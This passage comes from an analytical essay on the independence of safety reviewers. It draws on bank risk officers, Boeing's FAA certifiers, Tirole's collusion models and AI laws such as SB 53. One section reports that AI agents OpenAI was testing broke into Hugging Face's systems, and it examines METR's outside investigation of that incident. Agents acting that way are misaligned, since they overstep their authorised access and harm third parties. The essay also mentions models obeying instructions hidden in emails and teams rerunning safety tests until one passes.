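For illustration, suppose the cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to some figure above the risk manager's highest possible reward. The table shows how large the trader's reward for asset 1 can be, as a multiple of the reward for asset 2, before the trader ignores the signal.

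| Check on the trader | Signal right 60% of the time | Signal right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No risk manager | 1.50 | 2.33 |
| Risk manager earns the same from either asset | 2.25 | 5.44 |
| Risk manager earns twice as much from asset 1 | 1.13 | 2.72 |

A neutral risk manager more than doubles the temptation the trader can withstand when the signal is the better one, but the improvement is much smaller with the weaker signal. In that weaker case, a risk manager who profits from the riskier asset is worse than having no risk manager.

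Landier and colleagues show that the check also weakens when the trader's bonus becomes steeper or the risky asset becomes riskier. It can also fail if the trader can offer favours in return for approval, such as a lucrative job on the trading side. The more the trader stands to gain, the bigger the favour the trader can offer.

The model shows that a separate position is little protection if the reviewer's information is poor or the reviewer's career depends on the people under review. It doesn't test embedding reviewers in product teams. Its risk manager is always separate, and both people see the same signal, so it can't show whether moving reviewers closer to the work would improve their information.

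### When customers want safety

The commercial argument for embedding safety work in product teams is that customers want dependable products, so a good product team would build much of what a safety team asks for. A business that uses an AI model to process invoices doesn't want it to invent figures, leak them, or obey instructions hidden in a supplier's email. Fixing these problems is both safety work and product work, and dividing it between two departments could slow it down.

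Leaders of AI companies have made similar arguments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that safety and capabilities often have to advance together, and that "it's a false dichotomy to talk about them separately". He added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. His point was mainly about research and doesn't settle who should approve a release. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, made the commercial case in an interview with WIRED in December 2025. She argued that the market will reward safe AI because businesses prefer models that make fewer errors and produce less harmful content.

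The argument weakens when the harm falls on people who aren't customers, as in the earlier example of the hospital. Suppose a hazard would do $10 million of expected harm and cost $1 million to fix. If customers bear all of the harm, and the firm loses 30 cents of business for every dollar they suffer, the firm loses $3 million by leaving the hazard in place, so the fix pays for itself. If customers bear a tenth of the harm and strangers bear the rest, the firm loses only $300,000, and the fix doesn't pay unless a court or regulator raises that loss above $1 million.

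Harm that appears long after the sale has a similar effect, because the team may have collected its bonuses and moved on. In the hospital example, the attacker is also a customer, and a good filter makes the product worse for them. Customer demand is therefore a reason to trust product teams to prevent invented invoice figures, but not cyberattacks.

### Capture and mixed designs

Critics of embedding reply that the product team will capture its reviewers. Self-serving judgement affects anyone with a side to defend, and people who share a team's deadlines and successes also tend to adopt its view of what is acceptable. Landier and colleagues quote the head of risk management at KfW, a German bank, on the advantage of a central risk department's distance: "we are not involved at the personal level".

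Supporters of embedding can answer that distance doesn't prevent capture either. After the bank Société Générale lost $7.7 billion to a rogue trader in January 2008, its internal inquiry mentioned collusion by an employee in the middle office, which was separate from the trading desk. A reviewer in another building may still hope for a job on the product side, so who controls reviewers' careers may matter more than where they sit.

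In mixed designs, such as the one Hopkins proposes, safety staff work inside the product team but depend on the safety function for pay and promotion. The tester in the opening example would hear about the filter in its first week, and the executive who promised the date would have no control over the tester's pay or promotion. This arrangement is promising, but it won't remove friendships within the team, and the safety managers who decide on promotion will see little of the tester's daily work. They will be tempted to ask the product manager how the tester is doing, which would give the product manager a say in the tester's career.

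A firm can also have one specialist help the team design the filter and someone else in the safety function decide whether it is good enough. On Osborne's aircraft project, a product safety engineer had become the internal independent assessor. The assessor valued influencing decisions and advising on tasks that the company had documented poorly. The assessor's experience is useful, but an assessor who has told a team how to do something will find it awkward to report later that it was a mistake. Splitting the roles avoids this, but a second person then has to learn the product and will partly depend on what the first one passes on.

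The embedded specialist also needs a way to raise concerns without going through the product manager. Provan and colleagues suggest that safety staff in different departments can act as a parallel communication network, passing on information with little distortion because they share a vocabulary. If the safety function also had the kind of budget Woods recommends, it could send help when someone raised a concern.

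A firm could bar reviewers from joining a product team for a year or two after reviewing it. This would block job offers, the most obvious favour a product team can do a reviewer. It would also put off engineers who see a few years in safety as a step towards building products, and product teams may be more willing to listen to those engineers than to career reviewers.

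## The case that internal checks need outside backing

The firm itself sets up cooling-off periods, separate reporting lines and protected budgets, and it can withdraw them. BP's top safety job ranks lower today than it did in 2010, and by 2003 NASA was letting the shuttle programme decide how much safety oversight it needed. Neither organisation needed an outsider's permission. The argument for outside backing is that a firm able to dismiss, underfund or ignore its reviewers will do so once they interfere enough with its business.

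### How a firm sheds an expensive check

Suppose a firm's reviewers want to hold back a product worth $50 million. The firm can overrule them, replace the head of their department, cut their budget for next year or hire people who object less. It can give an ordinary business reason for each step, and an executive who would never order a reviewer to keep quiet may willingly approve a reorganisation that has the same effect.

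Competition adds to the pressure on a company to weaken its safety reviewers. Suppose two companies each earn $100 million a year while both keep strong reviewers. If one weakens its reviewers, it ships sooner and earns $130 million, while its rival earns $60 million. If both do, each earns $80 million. Each company earns more by weakening its reviewers whatever the other does, yet both end up earning less than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which one company's promise to be careful won't solve but a rule binding both could. The result depends on these invented figures. If customers valued safety enough that the careful company earned $90 million instead of $60 million, a company whose rival had weakened its reviewers would earn more by keeping its own strong.

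In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman describes an assessor who has to decide whether a self-driving taxi is safe enough for public roads. The assessor works for the head of engineering, who gets a huge bonus if the approval arrives on time and threatens to fire anyone who refuses it. Appealing to the chief executive doesn't help, because the chief executive will lose their own job if a late launch delays the next round of funding. Koopman deliberately combines these pressures, but thinks a small fraction of them would be enough to sway the assessor.

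ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, grades reviewers' independence by their distance from whoever did the work: a different person, a different team or a different department. Koopman finds this too simple, because a reviewer in another department may hold stock options worth a few million dollars that a late launch would make worthless. Koopman counts a review as independent only if the reviewers are technically competent and have no substantial incentive to reach a particular answer. Competence matters because an expert can easily talk an unqualified reviewer into approving something. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, requires reviewers to disclose conflicts of interest, and for life-critical systems it requires an external body to accredit their independence.

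Koopman also asks what happens if the assessment is negative. If a company can't release a product without a positive assessment, the pressure to meet the release date becomes pressure to pass the assessment. That gives managers a reason to fix problems, but also a reason to look for a lenient assessor, so someone else has to choose the assessor.

### Taking the levers away from the firm

One remedy would keep the reviewers inside the firm, where they can see the work, but take away the firm's means of controlling them. The law would guarantee their funding, perhaps through public money or a safety budget fixed as a share of the product budget. The reviewers would hire and fire their own colleagues, and would belong to a federation of safety teams that could support them in a dispute with their employer. They would have legal power to make the firm stop a release they thought would cause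 serious harm. Employees elsewhere in the firm who raised an alarm would get free legal help, and the firm could not use confidentiality agreements to silence them.

Supporters of internal checks with outside backing prefer them to a wholly separate inspectorate because most of the people who understand a new AI system work for the company that built it. The hazards of a restaurant kitchen, by contrast, are well known, so a visiting inspector can judge it.

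The remedy addresses the right weaknesses, but each part has problems. If the law required a safety budget equal to 10 percent of product spending, a firm that spent $1 billion on products would owe its reviewers $100 million. But it could relabel $60 million of routine quality testing as safety work and give them only $40 million. If a safety team controls its own hiring, lazy or obstructive members may be as hard to remove as brave ones. Reviewers who have a legal veto but no responsibility for the consequences of delay would probably use it too often, so a court or regulator would have to hear appeals within days. No country has tried the whole package on AI companies.

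### The price of an honest report

Economists have studied how a reviewer and the people under review can collude against their shared employer. Tirole (1985) models a business with an owner, a worker and a supervisor in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, the draft of an article published in 1986. The supervisor sees something about the work that the owner can't, and the worker can do the supervisor favours without the owner finding out. Tirole expects most of these favours to be non-monetary.

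In Tirole's most extreme example, the owner sees only that the goods have arrived and relies on the supervisor to count the faulty ones. The supervisor and the worker both do best if the supervisor hides the faults and they share the benefit, so the owner wouldn't hire a supervisor. This changes if the owner later sees a result that reflects the true quality of the goods, because the supervisor's pay can then depend on that result. Safety is close to the extreme example, because the result that would reveal a problem is often an accident that may not happen for years.

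A 1992 version of Tirole's model puts a price on honesty. Baliga (1999), in *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information*, sets out the rule. Suppose that a piece of evidence would cost the worker an amount D if the owner saw it. The worker will give up to D in favours to keep it hidden. Favours lose value on the way, so one that costs the giver 1 is worth only k to the supervisor, where k is at most 1. The best offer the worker can make is therefore worth kD, and the owner must pay the supervisor at least that much for the truth:

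reward ≥ k × D

If D is $2 million and k is 0.1, the owner must pay $200,000.

In the original setting, the evidence shows that a job was easy, so the owner can pay the worker D less for it. If the supervisor costs nothing apart from the reward, Baliga's formulas imply an average gain to the owner of

q × α × (1 − k) × D

where q is the chance that the job is easy and α is the chance that the supervisor then finds the evidence. The table uses a D of $2 million, a q of 0.5 and an α of 0.8.

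| Value of k | Reward for revealing the evidence | Owner's average gain from having a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $200,000 | $720,000 |
| 0.5 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
| 0.9 | $1,800,000 | $80,000 |

Anything that makes favours harder to deliver lowers k, and with it the reward needed to keep reviewers honest. A ban on moving from the safety function to the product team does this. Rotating reviewers does too, because long relationships, Tirole argues, make such bargains easier to enforce.

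The rule is harder to apply to a product release. The reward grows with D, so if the evidence would cost the product's leaders $50 million in bonuses and shares, the tester would need a $5 million reward, which few firms would pay. A reward for bad news also encourages false alarms. The basic rule assumes "hard" evidence, which a supervisor can hide but not invent, such as a recording of a filter failing, so it doesn't cover "soft" evidence such as a tester's hunch.

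Baliga shows that soft information can work too, at no extra cost, if the worker and the supervisor both know it. The owner asks each separately. If both report the evidence, the supervisor gets the reward. If both report nothing, the worker keeps the higher pay, and if they disagree, neither gets anything. But a product team can't confirm a hazard it doesn't know about, and a firm most needs a reviewer for those hazards.

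### When the owner would rather not know

The model assumes that the owner wants the truth, which is the point in doubt. Suppose a tester finds a hazard with a 5 percent chance of causing $200 million of harm, or $10 million on average. Fixing it would delay the release and cost the firm $2 million. If the firm expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, leaving the hazard in place costs it $1 million on average. The firm can spend $2 million to save $1 million, or release the product with a written warning on file that a court may later read. Either way, the firm is worse off for having learned of the hazard, so it won't pay $200,000 for the information.

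Spending $200,000 on the report and $2 million on the delay is worthwhile for the firm only if it would bear at least 22 percent of the harm. Courts, insurers and regulators can raise that share. An outsider with legal power can also act on the warning directly, even if the firm would rather not have received it.

Many owners want to know about safety risks because an accident can ruin them. The Macondo blowout cost BP tens of billions of dollars. But much of that came from courts and government claims, so outsiders gave BP part of its reason to care about safety.

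### Boeing's certifiers

At Boeing, for example, some reviewers have legal authority from an outside regulator, but the company still pays them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, authorises them to approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on its behalf. More than 1,000 people do this work, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the 2024 report of an expert panel that Congress ordered.

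Congress ordered the review after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software pushed the nose down and the crews could not recover. Boeing employees had approved the software's final design after a change made it much riskier, according to Aviación al Día (2021).

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a smaller decision that shows how a certifier can fail. The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when the two sensors measuring the wings' angle to the oncoming air disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing recorded that the alert didn't work on most of the fleet. An employee authorised to act for the FAA didn't immediately tell the agency, and agreed to postpone the repair until 2020 to coincide with a new version of the aircraft. The aircraft that crashed in 2018 had a faulty sensor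 of this type, and the committee thinks a working alert on an earlier flight might have exposed the fault.

Neither Boeing nor the FAA considered the alert critical to safety, and the committee's account of the decision mentions no threat to the employee. The certifier seems to have accepted the company's schedule as a good enough reason to wait, which looks more like capture than coercion.

Other certifiers did report pressure. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent said they had experienced "undue pressure", according to The New Daily (2020). BloombergQuint, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the figure at about one in three respondents and describes the pressure as "potential". In 2021, after the crashes and a new law, the FAA interviewed 32 of about 1,400 people involved in the arrangement, and 11 (34 percent) raised concerns. With so few interviews, the true share could be anywhere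 from a fifth to a half, even if the FAA chose the 32 at random. The figures are too rough to show a trend, but they give no sign that the problem had gone away.

The expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of documents and drew on seven surveys and over 250 interviews. It found that Boeing had reorganised the certifiers under new supervisors, which had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure.

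An engineer's company supervisor, who controlled pay and career, could also take part in the yearly audit of the engineer's certification work. The panel thought retaliation was still possible through salaries and the rankings that decide who is sent home without pay. Some certifiers described changes in their bosses' behaviour, or new assignments they hadn't asked for. Boeing couldn't give the panel any measurements showing whether its reforms were working.

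Tighter rules against interference made some employees hesitate to talk to a certifier about how to meet the safety requirements, because a heated conversation might look like interference. Separating certifiers from other employees can make people less likely to notice problems, even when everyone works for the same company.

The FAA did not always back the certifiers either. Its staff told the panel about cases where FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled the FAA's oversight team and the certifiers without consulting them. In a survey quoted by Shepardson, one FAA employee wrote that it was "a challenge to be an equal match with Boeing" in meetings. A certifier who expects FAA managers to give way has little reason to risk their career by objecting.

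The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). At a Senate hearing that April, the senator quoted by Senator Cantwell's office (2024) said interference was still happening, although the 2020 law had put the FAA in charge of these employees.

The FAA had also taken back some of Boeing's authority to certify finished aircraft. In July 2026, after an eight-month safety review, it restored that authority for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). In September, *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) revealed that Boeing had paid a penalty for production and safety violations on the 737. In November, the US transport department's inspector general began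 auditing how the FAA oversees manufacturers (Focal News, 2026, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*).

The regulator's power to withdraw Boeing's certification authority probably matters more than the fines. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $6.6 million, a fraction of the price of one 737 MAX, over violations that included undue pressure on certifiers. A manufacturer that loses the right to certify finished aircraft needs the regulator's inspectors for every delivery.

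*The Watchtower Imperative*, an article by Williams and Scurrell (2026), cites aviation as an industry that requires independent certification instead of taking manufacturers' word. That is the legal principle, but practice at Boeing has fallen short of it. The article's stronger argument is that the people who test AI models inside companies are mostly adult technical professionals, who may immediately recognize a message as manipulative when a child would take it for friendly conversation. Outsiders with other backgrounds could notice such hazards even if every insider were impartial.

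Boeing is strong evidence that legal authority doesn't protect reviewers whose pay and careers still depend on the firm, particularly when the regulator is outmatched. The case isn't representative of delegated certification, though, because investigators looked closely only after two crashes.

### Outside assessors and the firms that let them in

Reviewers who don't work for the company avoid the pay problem, at least in principle. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside auditors to verify the leading AI companies' safety claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. The auditors would interview staff, see confidential material such as records of how the company makes safety decisions, and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on.

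The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. The second level requires more access and a review of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach it soon. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to conduct audits at the top two levels.

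Brundage and colleagues recognise that auditors can also become dependent on the companies they audit. They propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that avoid this dependence, an idea tested in an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they know the difficulties first-hand but could also gain from the proposal.

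The outside investigation at OpenAI in August 2026 is a useful test because its terms are public. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study risks from AI, to examine the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms.

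The investigators spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice to clear up questions and give them more complete data. OpenAI also defined the scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July and left out earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and the company's plans for preventing a repeat. The investigators could therefore examine how the AI agents had behaved but not how well the company had responded.

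OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' recorded reasoning to 30, whereas the private version had more than 100. But the investigators could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they said it hadn't, except where the report indicated otherwise.

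METR had recently described what a thorough investigation would require, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The August terms met only some of those requirements.

| What METR wanted for outside investigators | What the August terms provided |
|---|---|
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |
| Complete transcripts or environments for reconstructing incidents | About 1,300 transcripts, with a small part of the relevant activity missing |
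| Interviews with staff | Staff answered questions |
| The ability to run all the models involved | Free credits for experiments |
| Searches of the training data | Earlier incidents during training were out of scope |

METR took no fee but accepted the credits, which it valued at about $400,000. It still depends on companies for access. The report acknowledges that METR's work relies on good relations with them, and that the investigators worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. These concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. METR is also one of the embedded assessors OpenAI announced in November, so it has a continuing relationship to protect.

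The investigators deserve credit for publishing all this, and so does OpenAI for letting them in before its own inquiry had finished. A commenter on a forum copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that US air-crash investigators have. Air-crash investigators don't need an airline's invitation, and the airline can't set their scope. The August arrangement was much better than no outside investigation, but OpenAI could have refused it.

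### What the law now requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to assigning responsibility for managing serious risks and to giving the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and information. The code's signs of a healthy risk culture include enough independence for the staff who assess risks, and no retaliation against workers who take concerns to the authorities. Signatories must also bring in qualified external evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that break the Act up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher.

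California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's internal governance and how it uses outside assessors, but the developer decides what those arrangements are. The law allows a company to weaken its framework, but makes material changes easier to see by requiring the company to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

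SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. The company may not punish them for reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and normally pass reports to officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

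The tester in the opening example would probably have the right kind of job to qualify for protection under SB 53. But unless the company has broken SB 53 itself, the danger reported must involve a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. A tester who isn't sure how serious a weak filter is may not know whether reporting it is protected. Legal protection is also slow to help someone who has been dismissed, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 illustrates.

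New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's approach to published frameworks, requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. It has no whistleblower scheme of its own, so employees must rely on New York's general labour law.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the opening example, each week of delay would cost the company several million dollars. A company that considered only the fine might decide to pay it, although a state lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and awkward questions. Neither state's law gives reviewers a veto, a guaranteed budget or any say in who hires them.

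### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stricter state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. As with submarine certification, the default would be to hold back until approval is given, so a company could no longer release a model simply by overruling its own reviewers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder and contains no binding federal safety standards.

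The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could hear about problems early, but the government would pay them and decide their promotions. Boeing's certifiers could also hear about problems early, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions. Government evaluators could still come to favor the company, through friendship or the hope of a much better-paid job there. The US nuclear regulator limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at each power plant. The AI evaluators would also need technical skill, or the companies would outmatch them as Boeing outmatched the FAA.

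The same draft would make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. This would give an owner who would rather not know more reason to find out, because the firm would expect to pay for a larger share of the harm. The incentive would be weaker for a disaster too large for the firm to pay for, since bankruptcy limits what it can lose.

None of the three proposals is law, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress approved it this month, AI companies wouldn't have to comply with them until mid-2028.

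## What measured evidence says about independence, rank and pay

BP's 2010 safety function, NASA's technical authority and the evaluators in the SAFE AI Act are all based on the assumption that reviewers do better work when someone outside the project pays and promotes them and receives their reports. Most research testing this assumption comes from banks, whose risk managers do much the same job as a safety function. Banks suit researchers because there are hundreds of them, the listed ones publish their top executives' pay, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 quickly showed which ones had taken on too much risk.

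### Risk managers before the crash

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored risk management at the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78 percent of the banking system's assets. Part of the score measures the standing of the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was among its five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The rest measures how well news about risk reached the board, based on how often the directors responsible for risk met and whether they had worked in banking.

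Banks with high scores in 2006 went into the crisis with fewer risky mortgage securities. During it, they had a smaller proportion of bad loans and their stock did slightly better. From 2000 to 2008, a one-standard-deviation rise in a bank's score went with a 0.62-standard-deviation fall in its tail risk, meaning its average loss on the stock market's worst days. If tail risk follows a bell curve, a fall of that size would make an average bank safer than about 73 percent of banks. The published version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which covers 1995 to 2010, also links higher scores to higher profits relative to assets, so the caution doesn't seem to have cost these banks much.

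The score combines rank, pay and the quality of the board, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, looked at the parts separately. Of the 372 US banks they started with, 49 had a chief risk officer on the executive board. For 85 of the 372, mostly the larger ones, they could find out whom the risk officer reported to. Between July 2007 and December 2008, banks whose risk officer reported to the board had significantly better share returns than the others, and banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive had significantly worse ones. Most of their other measures of how banks organised risk management had no clear relation to returns.

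This is the most direct support for a reporting line that bypasses the chief executive, but boards aren't always cautious. Aebi and colleagues describe two international studies of the same crisis, one of 98 banks, where those with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse, and one of 296 financial firms, where those with more independent directors did worse. The likely reason is that these boards had pushed for higher profits before the crisis, taking risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. A risk officer who took a warning to such a board might have had no more success than with the chief executive.

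A lender that plans to sell a mortgage to investors has less reason to check whether the borrower can repay it. In *Financial regulation and securitization*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009) studied how lenders in this position handled subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. According to Ellul and Yerramilli's summary, fewer mortgages defaulted at lenders where the risk manager received a larger share of the pay of the five best-paid executives.

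A risk manager's share of the top five executives' total pay is a rough measure of power. A risk manager who earns $2 million when the five earn $20 million in total has a 10 percent share. If the other four executives' combined pay falls from $18 million to $10 million, that share rises to 17 percent, even though the risk manager has no more influence than before.

Keys and colleagues also found that the more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans. They suggest that the lightly regulated lenders may have been careful because they were financially fragile. The result is some evidence against the view that regulation in general makes internal checks work, but it is little guide to the effect of a regulator that examines the particular decision.

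### Careful leaders and senior reviewers

All three studies share a serious weakness. Leaders who care about risk are likely both to promote their risk managers and to avoid dangerous business, so the two will be correlated even if the promotions have no effect.

In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, half have leaders who care about safety. Of these careful leaders, 80 percent give their reviewers high rank, compared with 20 percent of the other leaders. Over ten years, 5 percent of the careful firms and 20 percent of the others have a serious accident, and the reviewers' rank has no effect on the risk. A researcher who sorted the firms by reviewers' rank would find accidents at 8 percent of those with senior reviewers and 17 percent of those with junior ones, so high rank would appear to roughly halve the risk. But if a law forced every firm to promote its reviewers, the overall accident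 rate would stay at 12.5 percent.

Ellul and Yerramilli compare each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any attitude that never changes. They also use information from at least three years earlier to isolate changes in the score that recent events didn't cause. The result holds under both methods, so a fixed attitude can't explain it. A change of leadership could still explain it, because a new chief executive might promote the risk officer and sell the riskiest assets in the same year.

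Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no good statistical remedy. They would need something that changed banks' reporting lines without changing anything else about the banks, and they know of nothing that did.

### Appointing a risk officer is not enough

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found in *The Hazards of Expert Control* that banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new and complex derivatives that worried regulators. They studied the 157 largest US banks, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017).

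They offer two explanations. The first is that the new risk officers saw their job as getting the best return for a given amount of risk, and derivatives seemed a good way to do it. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell says that these officers "rebranded themselves" and cut the financial cushions that protected their banks, on the grounds that a margin for error did nothing for shareholders. The second is that other managers may have relaxed because somebody else was now in charge of risk. An account from the University of Toronto likens the appointments to making a pyromaniac the fire warden. That is unfair to people who were doing what many shareholders wanted, but it describes a form of capture that high rank won't prevent, since an executive who joins the top team may adopt its goals.

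This finding has the same weakness as the more favourable ones, but the bias may run in the opposite direction. A bank that plans to trade more derivatives has a good reason to hire a risk officer first. A better test would study banks that were required to create the post.

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the 2008 financial crisis, led to rules requiring listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and that committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared large banks that had to make these changes with large banks that already met the requirements. It measured risk by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day.

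The law required 14 banks to add a risk committee, while 38 already had one. Share prices became less volatile in both groups after the law, and adding the committee made no detectable difference. The researchers also found no difference between banks just above the $10 billion threshold and those just below it.

The study gives no good evidence that requiring banks to add a chief risk officer makes them riskier, and no evidence that it makes them safer. Risk appeared to rise by about 23 percent of its typical level at the banks that had to add one, but there were only four of them, and the increase disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. The banks that already had risk officers had been more volatile during the crisis, so their volatility had more room to fall afterwards, which made the other four look riskier by comparison.

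Balasubramanyan and colleagues mention that the word "risk" appeared an average of 170 times in banks' filings in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. Talking about risk is easy to count but may leave the risk unchanged, as is true of much of the safety work that Rae and Provan describe.

These results are compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's. Their score is higher when the risk officer is well paid relative to the chief executive and when directors understand banking, while the Dodd-Frank study mostly measures whether the post or committee exists. A bank can hire a risk officer to satisfy the law and then ignore them. A rule that required real influence might do better, but it would be much harder to write. One later study, *Risk governance*, looked at a more demanding practice, in which the board helps decide how much risk the bank will accept. It found that US banks that did this performed better,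 and it also linked the practice to tail risk, though those banks may also have had more careful leaders.

### What the averages miss at HBOS

A bank can also keep a senior risk post but remove the person who holds it. Paul Moore lost his job as head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, in the mid-2000s. HBOS needed rescuing in the autumn of 2008. In 2009 Moore told a parliamentary committee that he had been dismissed for warning the bank's leaders that it was growing too fast and selling too hard, and that his replacement came from the sales side and had never worked in risk management.

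HBOS denied that Moore lost his job because of his warnings. It had asked the accounting firm KPMG to investigate his complaint, and KPMG sided with the bank. But KPMG was the bank's auditor, so its finding is weaker evidence than an independent firm's would be. Many of Moore's warnings were about pressure on branch staff to sell, whereas most of the losses that caused HBOS to fail came from lending to companies and property developers. The bank might therefore have failed even if its leaders had done everything he asked.

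The case is still a problem for anyone who measures independence from published documents. If a bank replaces a risk officer who raises objections with a compliant one on the same pay, its score doesn't change, even if everyone in the risk function has learned that people who object are replaced. Turnover and the backgrounds of new appointees would be better signs, but companies seldom publish why someone left.

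### A bank that changed its own rule

The best evidence about reviewers inside a firm comes from a single European bank. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied about 76,000 home loan applications that the bank received between February 2008 and September 2011. Loan officers earned more if they lent more. Risk managers had a fixed salary and could reject any application that the bank's rules sent to them. If too many loans went bad, the bank blamed the risk managers rather than the loan officers.

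The bank's computer rated each applicant, with 1 the best rating. At first, risk managers reviewed only loans for more than the home's value. In May 2009 the bank extended the reviews to several other groups of loans. The most important group was loans for 90 to 100 percent of the home's value to applicants rated 6 or worse. An applicant rated 5 still needed only the loan officer's approval for the same kind of loan.

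Applicants rated 6 looked slightly riskier than those rated 5, so they should have defaulted slightly more often. After the change, 4.36 percent of the loans rated 5 defaulted within two years, but only 2.54 percent of those rated 6 did. Before May 2009, there was no such drop between the two ratings. Allowing for the underlying trend, Berg estimates that the review prevented about 2.8 defaults per 100 loans. A separate comparison of the newly reviewed groups with the rest, before and after May 2009, suggests that the review cut the odds of default by almost 60 percent.

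Differences in how careful banks' leaders are can explain little of this result, because applicants rated 5 and those rated 6 dealt with the same bank, under the same chief executive, in the same months.

Loan officers could have spoiled the comparison by adjusting an applicant's details to avoid a review. This was a reasonable concern. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examined lending in which a computer score alone decided whether applicants got a loan, and found that loan officers paid by volume increasingly entered the same application several times to get it approved. The bank's system had stored the first figures officers typed in, so Berg sorted the loans by those instead, and the effect shrank only from 3.3 defaults per 100 loans to 2.9.

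An AI company that relied on test scores without a reviewer would encourage the same behaviour. If a model has a 30 percent chance of passing a noisy safety test on each run, a team allowed to run the test five times and report the best result has an 83 percent chance of reporting a pass.

The risk managers at the bank Berg studied didn't know more than the loan officers. They all worked in one city, never spoke to borrowers, and relied on documents that the loan officers sent them. The benefit of involving them was no larger when the loan officer was inexperienced, which suggests that they weren't just better at the job. In slides for a Chicago talk, Berg compares them with the devil's advocate, the official who used to argue against making someone a saint, and who "doesn't know more, but different incentives". The risk managers didn't miss a lot despite working at a distance, perhaps because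 an income statement and a valuation contain most of what a lender needs to know. Supporters of embedding would have expected them to miss more.

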